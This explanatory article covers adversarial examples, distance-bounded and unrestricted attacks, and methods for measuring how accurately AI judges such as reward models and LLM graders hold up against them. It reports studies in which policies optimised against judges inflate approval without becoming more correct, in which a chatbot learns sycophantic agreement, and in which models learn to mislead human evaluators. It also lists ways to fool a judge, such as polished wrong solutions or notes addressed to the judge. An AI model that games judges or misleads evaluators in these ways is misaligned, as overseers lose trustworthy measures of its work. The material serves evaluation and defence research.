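# Unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples, and how to measure a judge's accuracy against them

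## Judges, adversarial examples and the distance bound

An adversarial example is an input that a person or process has made to cause a model's error. Spammers and malware authors were making such inputs, and security researchers were studying them, before the subject became popular in image recognition. Most research since then has dealt with image classifiers, using pictures that the classifier gets right and changing them so slightly that a person would hardly notice. An attacker who may submit any input has far more options. Attackers usually have this freedom against judges, the people and models that grade the outputs of AI systems, because a judge reads whole answers, essays or programs, and anyone who wants its approval can write a new one from scratch.

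### What a judge is

A judge can be a human rater, a reward model or an LLM grader. A reward model is a neural network that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, as *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes, and then train the policy (the model whose outputs the judge assesses) to earn high scores from it. An LLM grader is a large language model with written grading instructions. Some graders also receive the correct answer. For example, all 60 grader designs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) received the question, the answer to be graded and a verified solution, and returned "true" or "false". A reference-free judge receives only the question and the output.

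A judge can be treated as a classifier that sorts outputs into right and wrong. If it gives scores, a cut-off turns them into verdicts. Zhou (2026) models an LLM judge this way in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, as a "noisy binary classifier of correctness". This approach requires a ground truth, meaning the correct verdict from a source independent of the judge under test, such as an answer key or software tests. It also ignores degrees of quality, which matter much more for essays than for arithmetic.

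Suppose a judge grades 100 outputs that nobody chose with the judge in view.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Clean accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on such outputs, which is (54 + 30) / 100, or 84%. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, 54 / 60 or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, 10 / 40 or 25%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates the same way, from counts on a small labelled set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which treats human labels as the truth, uses the statistical terms sensitivity for the true-positive rate and specificity for one minus the false-positive rate.

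Clean accuracy alone can mislead because it depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. If the same judge, with the same two rates, is given 20 correct outputs and 80 wrong ones, it accepts 18 of the correct outputs and 20 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 78%, but more than half of the outputs it accepts are wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a related effect in LLM judges. Their raw agreement with the labels exceeded Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by an average of 38.6 percentage points on one benchmark and 10.2 on another.

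The share of accepted outputs in the table can also mislead a developer who watches nothing else. It is 64%, close to the true 60%, because ten wrongful acceptances and six wrongful rejections nearly cancel. An attacker increases the wrongful acceptances without changing the wrongful rejections, so the errors no longer offset each other.

### Small changes and the epsilon-ball

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition from Ian Goodfellow and co-authors, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a machine learning model err. This definition sets no limit on the size of the change. The focus on small changes goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues discovered that they could change a neural network's answer by altering pictures too faintly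 for people to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of their pictures, which shows a dog that the network took for an ostrich.

To say exactly what "small" means, researchers write an image as a list of pixel values and measure the distance between two lists. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in common use, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

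- L0 distance counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square each difference, add up the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel.

Suppose a daytime picture has three grey pixels with brightnesses (0.50, 0.40, 0.75). A crude classifier labels a picture "day" if its average brightness is above 0.5 and "night" otherwise. The average here is 0.55, so the classifier correctly labels the picture "day". An attacker who wants the label "night" can lower the average to 0.45 in several ways, and how these changes rank by size depends on the norm used to measure them.

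| Change | New picture | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim every pixel by 0.10 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.65) | 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Dim only the last pixel by 0.30 | (0.50, 0.40, 0.45) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An epsilon-ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of a starting input, under a chosen norm. With the L-infinity norm and ε = 0.10, the ball around the picture is a small cube. The evenly dimmed picture lies on the cube's surface, and the picture with one dark pixel lies outside it. A rule that allows any change to a single pixel would instead include the picture with one dark pixel and exclude the evenly dimmed one.

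The standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They let the attacker pick the worst allowed change for each data point, and then average the resulting loss over the data. Counting correct answers in place of loss turns this into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = E over (x, y) of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) = y } ]

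x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and f the classifier. The term 1{…} is 1 when the classifier's answer is right and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image counts as wrong if any change in the ball makes the classifier answer incorrectly. E is the average over the data.

Suppose the test has four pictures and the attacker is limited to an L-infinity distance of ε = 0.10, so it can shift a picture's average by at most 0.10. The day picture above can fall from 0.55 to 0.45, which makes the classifier get it wrong. Another day picture can fall only from 0.80 to 0.70, and a night picture can rise only from 0.30 to 0.40, so the classifier still gets both right. A second night picture has an average of 0.52, so the classifier gets it wrong even without an attack. Clean accuracy is therefore 3 / 4 and robust accuracy is 2 / 4. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean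 accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged.

The formula uses the label y for every point in the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses radii small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball, so the evaluator never has to relabel anything. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so evaluators run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

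Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, attacks are usually limited to an L-infinity change of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at that limit. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy in 2017 by training on adversarial examples. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 75.28% robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy of 93.6% is about one point below the ordinary network's.

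A distance bound is poorly suited to a judge of free-form answers, because changing one word can make a correct answer wrong and a complete rewrite can leave it correct.

### Inputs outside the ball

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) drop the distance limit from the definition of an adversarial example in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for a legitimate image x, and o(x) the correct label. A perturbation-based adversarial example must satisfy f(x) ≠ o(x) and lie within ε of a test image that has the same correct label and that the classifier gets right. An unrestricted adversarial example only has to satisfy f(x) ≠ o(x), so every perturbation-based example is also an unrestricted one. Taken literally, this broader definition includes every ordinary mistake, so any imperfect classifier has unrestricted adversarial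 examples. An evaluator needs to know how much searching it takes to find them.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) points out that, under the wider definition, the correct label can no longer come from the test set, so someone has to establish it afresh.

Definitions of unrestricted adversarial examples vary. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise the literature as imprecise and propose a stricter definition. They require an original image, a change that doesn't affect how humans label it, and human ratings showing that the new image looks about as natural as the original. They exclude images generated from scratch. This definition suits the study of altered photographs, but a wrong answer to a maths question has no original that it must resemble, so Song and colleagues' broader definition is more useful for judges.

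An attacker makes a semantic adversarial example by changing something meaningful in the input, such as a colour, a pose, a choice of words or a step in an argument. These changes usually put the result far outside any small distance bound around the original, because even recolouring one wall in an image can alter thousands of pixels.

Attacks also differ in whether they change the correct verdict. A content-preserving attack changes the judge's verdict while the correct one stays the same, whereas a meaning-altering attack changes the correct verdict without changing the judge's. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to test process reward models, which score a solution step by step. It checks whether the score holds steady when only the style changes and drops when the logic breaks.

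| Kind | Image example | Text example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | A newly made stop sign, in another font and size, that people recognise and the classifier does not | A wrong solution, written from scratch, that the judge accepts |
| Semantic | A photograph with a recoloured background wall, which the classifier now mislabels | A solution with an unfounded assumption added to one step, which the judge still accepts |
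| Content-preserving | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped so that the copyright filter misses it | The correct step "2 + 4 + 6 = 12" in new words, which the judge now rejects |
| Meaning-altering | A handwritten 3 that extra pen strokes turn into an 8, while the classifier still answers 3 | A question about a 3-mile walk that now says 8 miles, above the old solution, which the judge still accepts |

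The stop sign comes from Song and colleagues, the recoloured wall from Fazlija and colleagues, and the boxing match from Gilmer and colleagues. The added assumption, the reworded step and the 8-mile walk are based on edits by Tiwari and colleagues. The categories overlap; for example, the recoloured wall is also content-preserving.

A content-preserving attack can lower the judge's true-positive rate by making a correct output look bad, or raise its false-positive rate by making a wrong output look good. A meaning-altering attack on an output that the judge rightly accepts produces a false positive whenever it succeeds.

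### Attackers without malice

Most judges of AI outputs face optimization pressure rather than a deliberate attacker. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. Any process that selects outputs or trains a model to win a judge's approval will find outputs the judge wrongly approves as well as those it rightly approves, because the process rewards both equally.

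The simplest such process is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If the errors of the earlier judge, with its 25% false-positive rate, were independent between draws, the chance of it accepting at least one wrong answer to a question the policy always gets wrong would be 1 − 0.75ⁿ. This is 25% for one draw, 68% for four and 99% for sixteen. In practice, answers to the same question resemble each other, so the chance rises more slowly, though still steeply. Zhou tested this on programming problems with an LLM judge, using hidden software tests as ground truth. Going from one candidate to sixteen widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

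Training goes further because it changes what the policy writes. The policy usually earns the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, so a good fit to that data gives little assurance about the outputs that training will reach. The training signal itself can be the adversary, as in an everyday case from *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), where a chatbot has learned to agree with ambiguous requests when it should push back.

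Zhou tested whether rewarding a judge's approval causes the judge's acceptance rate to inflate. A small language model answered school maths questions without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and then trained on its own verdicts about those answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key and changed nothing else, the inflation disappeared. With a model from another family, two of the five runs that rewarded the model's own verdicts showed no inflation.

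Human raters can be fooled too. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguise deceive people, and Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their human evaluators.

To measure a judge's accuracy against unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples, the evaluator first checks whether any distance bound fits the judge's inputs, then chooses which inputs the attacker may submit. Only then can the evaluator define adversarial accuracy, which is the judge's accuracy against a stated attacker with a stated search budget. Next, the evaluator chooses how to decide the correct verdict on unlabelled inputs. The evaluator then runs the attacks, starting with generated and edited images, followed by paraphrases, planted errors and empty answers in text, and then search by selection and training. Before reporting a number, the evaluator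 checks that the attack was strong enough for the result to be meaningful. If the developers retrain the judge, they have to test it again with new attacks.

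## Checking whether a distance bound fits the judge's inputs

An epsilon-ball is a sensible limit on an attacker only if four things hold:

1. There is a starting input whose correct label the evaluator already knows.
2. The distance tracks meaning, so that inputs near the starting input mean much the same thing and inputs far from it do not.
3. The correct label stays the same everywhere inside the ball.
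4. The attacker has to stay inside the ball.

Slightly altered photographs meet these conditions fairly well, though less well than researchers once assumed. Free-form answers mostly fail them. Evaluators should check whether the judge's inputs meet the conditions before running any attack, because a judge can look robust within the distance bound while accepting most of the wrong answers a policy would write.

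### A starting input with a known label

Every attack on an image benchmark starts from a labelled picture in the test set, but a policy that writes a new answer has no comparable starting point to alter. Gilmer and colleagues describe the same situation in email, where some spammers send their advertisements as pictures to get past filters. The spammers compose the whole picture themselves, so there is no original to measure its distance from.

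An evaluator can use answers that experts have already graded as starting points and edit them. This tests how the judge handles altered copies of those answers, but it leaves out wrong answers built on an idea that no answer in the benchmark uses. A policy searching for approval may well find some of these. If the judge receives a verified solution, centring the ball on it can also miss attacks, because the wrong answer that an attacker wants approved may look nothing like the verified one.

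### A distance that tracks meaning

Suppose the task is to prove that 91 is not prime. The evaluator uses edit distance, the smallest number of words you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Each number or symbol counts as a word.

| Answer | Correct? | Distance from the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 91 = 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime. | Yes | 0 |
| 91 = 7 × 18, so 91 is not prime. | No, because 7 × 18 = 126 | 1 |
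| Multiplying seven by thirteen gives ninety-one, a composite number. | Yes | 10 |

With a limit of one word, the ball contains the false proof and excludes the correct rewording. Raising the limit to ten words adds the rewording, but also every other text of up to ten words, including "91 is prime". No limit in between works either. The problem is worse in a page-long proof, where a complete rewording may be hundreds of words away but a false version is still one digit away.

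Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this problem is general. They call a distance aligned with the correct labels if, from any input, everything with the same label is closer than everything with a different label. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could store one labelled example of each class and correctly label every new input by finding the nearest example. A developer with an aligned distance for proofs could grade them by comparing each with one good proof and one bad one, and would not need a judge. The result applies to distances that must work for every input, so a small ball around a particular input may still be safe.

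Distances between pictures have the same weakness. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes little difference to a viewer but is a large change under any of the usual norms. For example, the shift can turn a row of four pixels with brightnesses (0, 1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 1, 0). All four pixels change by the full range, so the L0 distance is 4, the L2 distance is 2 and the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest values possible for four pixels.

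Conversely, pictures at the same L2 distance from a photograph can differ greatly in how much they resemble it. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of such pictures, made by Wang and Bovik. In a starker example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one picture and added random noise of the same L2 size, which viewers can't see, in another. A classifier should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but an L2 limit allows both changes or neither. Raising the limit doesn't help, because it admits more pictures that look obviously different along with those that look the same. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) write in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a small norm is sufficient but not necessary for a change to go unnoticed.

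For text, an obvious repair is to measure distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to get similar lists. Developers often compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tests several software checks that rely on this score. One of them, from a working system, was meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original, which it did when the similarity fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The check also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every rewrite in the test. Frias also tested an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building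 applications on language models. At its default setting, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

Frias then compared edits that reversed a text's meaning with rewrites that preserved it, using nine embedding set-ups and 20 original texts. In all 180 cases, the reversal moved the embedding less than the faithful rewrite did. Most of this gap comes from shared wording, because the reversals kept most of the original words and the rewrites kept very few. When Frias compared reversals and rewrites that shared equally many words with the original, the effect disappeared or went the other way. In that comparison, the two best embedding models scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

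Some embeddings do capture meaning, then, and the samples were small, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator. For an adversarial test, however, the comparison with unequal wording is more relevant, because an attacker chooses the words and can keep nearly all of them.

### A label that stays constant inside the ball

An attack can also exploit a classifier that reacts too little to changes in its input. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term invariance-based adversarial example for the product of a meaning-altering attack, an input whose correct label has changed while the classifier's answer has not. They completely replaced the visible content of photographs without changing a network's scores for any of the 1,000 possible classes.

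Those changes were large, but a follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), shows that the same failure occurs within a norm limit. It begins with an extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label. No change to the input can alter its answer, so it is perfectly stable but useless. A judge that accepts everything is just as stable, and it gets a robust accuracy of 100% if the evaluator starts only from correct answers and assumes that small edits keep them correct.

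The main experiments use MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Researchers considered robustness to small changes nearly solved on this dataset. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 test digits and searched for small changes that would make people see each one as a different digit. Their program looked for the most similar training picture of another digit, allowing slight shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

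| Limit on the change | Success of the automated attack | Success of digits edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (L0, about 26 on average in successful cases) | 55% | Not reported |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The labels of unaltered digits were not in doubt, since all the raters agreed on 98 out of 100.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, it gives the original label to every picture within an L-infinity distance of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that distance, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time. But it agreed with the human raters on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the 50 examples edited by hand. The proof is correct, but the classifier keeps the original label even when the change to the picture has made a different label correct.

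Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the automated examples that had changed the labels people gave at a distance of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the raters 51% of the time. A robust model called Binary-ABS agreed only 8% of the time, although its robust accuracy at that distance, measured the usual way, was 60%. A limit of 0.4 is generous when brightness runs only from 0 to 1. A smaller limit makes the original labels more reliable, but Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to their attack than an undefended model.

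Newer evidence comes from photographs altered within the limit that researchers normally use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 73.71% robust accuracy at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. They showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the classifier, and judged 727 invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the classifier. Removing the invalid images raised the classifier's robust accuracy to 79.49%. All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result casts doubt on RobustBench's assumption that labels stay fixed at this radius.

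Robust accuracy was too high in the MNIST study because the classifier was marked correct for keeping labels that no longer fit the altered images. It was too low in the CIFAR-10 study, where the classifier often changed its answer when people changed theirs and was marked wrong for it. An evaluator who never relabels the altered inputs can't tell which error is larger.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found the same trade-off in text. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One attack replaced words with synonyms, which should have left the correct label unchanged. The other replaced a single word with its opposite, which should usually have changed the label. Training BERT, an early language model, to withstand the synonym attack lowered that attack's success rate from 37% to 11% but raised the opposite-word attack's success rate from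 57% to 63%. With RoBERTa, a related model, the opposite-word attack's success rate rose from 56% to 67%.

Both kinds of swap need checking. A thesaurus may list "competition" as a synonym for "race", but that swap ruins the phrase "the whole race of human kind". Changing "great" to "bad" may alter a part of the sentence that doesn't affect the label. Even so, the result suggests that training a judge to ignore small changes in wording may also teach it to ignore a changed digit.

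### An attacker who has to stay inside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues' main objection concerns the attacker's motives. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers gave security as the reason, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need changes that people could not detect, but found none.

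In one of the usual examples, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a spray intended to overexpose photographs of the licence plate. Someone who tricks a cash machine into misreading a cheque still has to get past the bank teller who later looks at it. In many of these cases a subtle change would have advantages, such as taking longer to discover, but if it failed, the attacker could still try a cruder one.

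They also removed the distance limit and tested the MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had yet broken under its own L-infinity limit of 0.3. When the attacker could change the background freely as long as the digit stayed readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to fool the classifier.

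An attacker may not need to change the input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that increases robustness but also causes more ordinary errors makes this attack easier. For a judge, the equivalent is a policy that submits ordinary wrong answers until the judge accepts one.

A failed search from 2018 can't prove that no such case exists, and Gilmer and colleagues allow that one may appear. But their argument is stronger for judges of free-form answers than it was for cameras and cheques. Nobody compares the policy's answer with an earlier version of it, so the policy gains nothing by staying close to one. The drift penalty in training limits how much the probabilities of the policy's answers change, not how far one text may be from another, so it is better to treat it as part of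 the search budget than as a distance bound.

### What the bound is good for

The bound still has advantages. One is that the evaluator can reuse each original picture's label instead of relabelling the altered version. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, and note that it is hard to evaluate a model automatically without the bound. They add that the researchers who introduced the bounded problem meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder ones. Those solutions had not carried over by 2018.

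The bound also makes results comparable. Everyone who tests a CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255 uses an attacker with the same limit, so a leaderboard can rank methods and show progress over the years. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that limits on the attacker can reflect what a real attacker is able to do. Limits can also make a test informative, since an attacker without them can usually get past any defence.

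Finally, a distance bound makes certificates possible. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer on a given input, so it requires an exact definition of the allowed changes. Certificates give a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. If 60 of 100 pictures have certificates and the best known attack breaks 25, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%. Schwinn and colleagues note that this interval is often wide and that most certification methods don't scale to large datasets, let alone to large language models. A certificate also depends on the labels, as the MNIST classifier with its 87% guarantee showed.

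Research on language models has largely given up the distance bound, and some researchers who once criticized the bound now miss it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an essay first titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that staying robust within the norm ball is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that the norm ball allowed quantitative comparison. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this essay and the 2020 study that exposed the norm ball's faults on MNIST.

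The essay uses jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce forbidden content, to explain why the bound disappeared. With images, the correct answer depends on the input, so researchers needed a rule to stop an attack from simply replacing a cat with a dog. With jailbreaks, the forbidden content should never appear whatever the prompt, so any prompt is allowed and there is no natural limit. As a result, researchers struggle to compare attacks and defences. They also have to decide whether an output is harmful, and often leave this to an LLM judge that may itself be open to attack. A defence that filters outputs in the same way as the judge can get a near-perfect score without being effective on the prompts where the judge fails.

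A judge of free-form answers falls between these two cases. The attacker may write anything, as with jailbreaks, but the correct verdict depends on the answer, as with images. Where an answer key or software tests exist, an attack succeeds if the answer is wrong and the judge accepts it. Success is therefore much easier to define for a maths judge than for jailbreaks, but for a judge of essays it is as hard to define as it is for jailbreaks. Limiting the attacker remains difficult for both judges. Schwinn and colleagues say that norms and edit distance fail to capture the meaning of a language model's outputs, which are what a judge reads.

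Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on vague, unbounded problems are worth demonstrating when the possible harm is clear. For scientific progress, they recommend narrower problems with exact rules, such as limited changes to a sentence or prompts with a fixed-length prefix. Critics reply that the field is right to tackle real security problems directly. Someone measuring a particular judge can report both a bounded test of stability and an unrestricted test, as long as readers don't mistake one for the other.

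A bounded test makes sense for a few kinds of judge:

- **Judges that read images.** A grader that looks at screenshots or photographed homework should give the same verdict when faint noise covers the page. A small L-infinity limit suits this test because black ink stays black. An L0 or L2 limit is riskier. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a small L2 change can hide a small object, and in a sum the small object may be a decimal point.
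- **Judges with accessible internals.** An evaluator can disturb the numbers inside the judge directly, within a ball around the embedding of a real answer. Distances are well defined there and automated search works better than it does on words. But a disturbed embedding may correspond to no text that anyone could write, and a text that fools the judge may have its embedding far outside the ball. The test can reveal a weak spot, but it can't measure adversarial accuracy.
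- **Judges of edited text.** If the policy may only make listed substitutions in a fixed document, the list itself is a bound. People still have to check that each substitution leaves the correct verdict as it was.

### A checklist for the reader's own judge

- **Name the starting input.** If the policy writes its answers from scratch, there is no ball to draw, and the evaluator needs an unrestricted test.
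- **Measure the distance on real pairs.** Take about 20 graded answers. For each, write a complete rewording that stays correct and the smallest edit that makes it wrong, then compare the distances. If the wrong versions are closer, no radius will work. *Sentence Smith* (2025) automates the production of such near-copies with a changed meaning.
- **Add a control.** *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) inserts a single "not" into a sentence and compares the effect with that of a harmless insertion of the same length. If both move the embedding equally far, the distance reflects wording.
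- **Relabel the edge of the ball.** Ask people who haven't seen the original labels to grade a sample of inputs altered as much as the limit allows. If they often disagree with the original labels, shrink the ball or give it up.
- **Ask what keeps the attacker inside.** If the only answer is that the benchmark forbids leaving, report the result as a test of stability under small changes.

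## Choosing which inputs the attacker may submit

An evaluator who drops the epsilon-ball constraint still has to specify which inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues sort the options into five classes. In the two narrowest, the attacker receives an input drawn from ordinary data and may only modify it. In the other three, the attacker creates the input from scratch, and any restriction applies only to the result.

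Suppose a judge grades answers to the question "A train covers 60 km in 45 minutes. What is its average speed?" The correct answer is 80 km/h. One solution treats 45 minutes as 0.45 hours and gets 133 km/h, and the judge rejects it. The attacker wants the judge to accept a wrong answer.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Case from Gilmer and colleagues | Case for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
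| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found | The rejected solution with invisible characters added |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast, filmed again from a television screen | The same solution in polished prose, still dividing by 0.45 |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards look on | A new wrong solution that reads like an honest attempt |
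| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | Malware rewritten so that a scanner misses it, though it still works | Any text that gives the speed as 133 km/h |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever a thief holds up to the face lock of a stolen phone | Any text, including a blank page or a note addressed to the judge |

Undetectable changes mostly test a judge for software faults, because no policy needs them. Content-preserving changes suit a policy that edits other people's text, such as a tool that tidies up students' solutions before a judge grades them.

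Whether the non-suspicious class applies depends on whether anyone besides the system under attack is watching. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the disguised visitor has to look like a real person only because there are guards. Without guards, the case would belong to the unconstrained class. Similarly, a policy has to write plausible answers only if someone reads a sample of them and would stop the training run on finding gibberish.

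A content constraint applies when the attacker needs the judge to accept one particular message. For example, a supplier may need a judge to approve a report stating that a faulty part passed its tests. The constraint does not apply to a policy in training, because any wrong answer that earns reward is a successful attack.

A wide class of allowed inputs can make the test too easy for the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues kept a distance limit in their study of meaning-altering attacks for this reason. Without one, an attacker who starts from a picture of an 8 could submit any ordinary picture of another digit that the classifier labels as an 8. Gilmer and colleagues ask for rules under which no practical attack or defence always wins. For a judge, limiting how much the attacker may search can meet this requirement without limiting what the attacker may write.

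### The bird-or-bicycle contest

A full set of rules also specifies who decides the correct label, what the classifier may do when it is unsure, and who wins. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives such rules for a public contest in which defenders submit programs that tell birds from bicycles and attackers submit pictures to fool them. People find the task easy on almost any picture, and ordinary classifiers can get every clean test picture right.

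Under the rules in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), attackers may submit any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle, including photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. At least three people label each picture, and it counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two and not the other, so a picture of a bird riding a bicycle is invalid. The bird or bicycle must also be real or photorealistic, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture.

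The defending program answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To qualify, it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, and it may abstain on the rest. It may abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures, but one confident mistake on a valid picture breaks it. Half of the prize money goes to the first defence that remains unbroken for 90 days after a prize for breaking it is offered, and the other half is for attackers.

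Several further rules close loopholes:

- Attackers can read the program's code and its trained weights, so a defence can't win by keeping them secret.
- The organisers publish the attacks every week, and a new defence must withstand all the earlier ones.
- Defenders can appeal against a label. Before paying the main prize, the organisers also recheck every picture that the labellers rejected, in case one of them was a valid attack.
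- A defence might abstain on everything except pictures like those in the qualifying set. The organisers keep that set private and reserve the right to run more tests. Abstaining because a picture looks tampered with is perfectly legal.

Most of this also applies to a judge of written answers. Such a judge can abstain by passing the answer to a person or, in training, by giving no reward. The 80% requirement matters just as much, because without it a judge could look very safe by refusing to grade anything difficult.

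Two of the contest's rules suit a contest better than a measurement. The first counts a judge as broken after one mistake, so it doesn't distinguish a judge that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand from one that wrongly accepts one in four, a difference an evaluator usually needs to know. The second excludes ambiguous pictures, but a policy in training can write vague answers if the judge rewards them. An evaluator who discards answers on which the graders disagree should at least report how many there were and how often the judge accepted them.

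*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes another contest, which required changes to preserve an image's content despite the word "unrestricted" in its name. Entrants had to fool classifiers by altering photographs that the organisers had chosen. In the final stage, the organisers ran the entrants' programs on 5,000 private photographs. Human scorers then checked that each successful result still meant the same as the original and looked good.

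### What the warm-up measured

Before opening the bird-or-bicycle contest, the organisers ran a warm-up against three fixed attacks. One changed pixels within an L-infinity ball, another changed them within an L2 ball, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. The scores below are percentages of correct answers at 80% coverage, which allows abstaining on a fifth of the pictures.

| Defence | Submitted | Clean pictures | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
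|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| TRADESv2, by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

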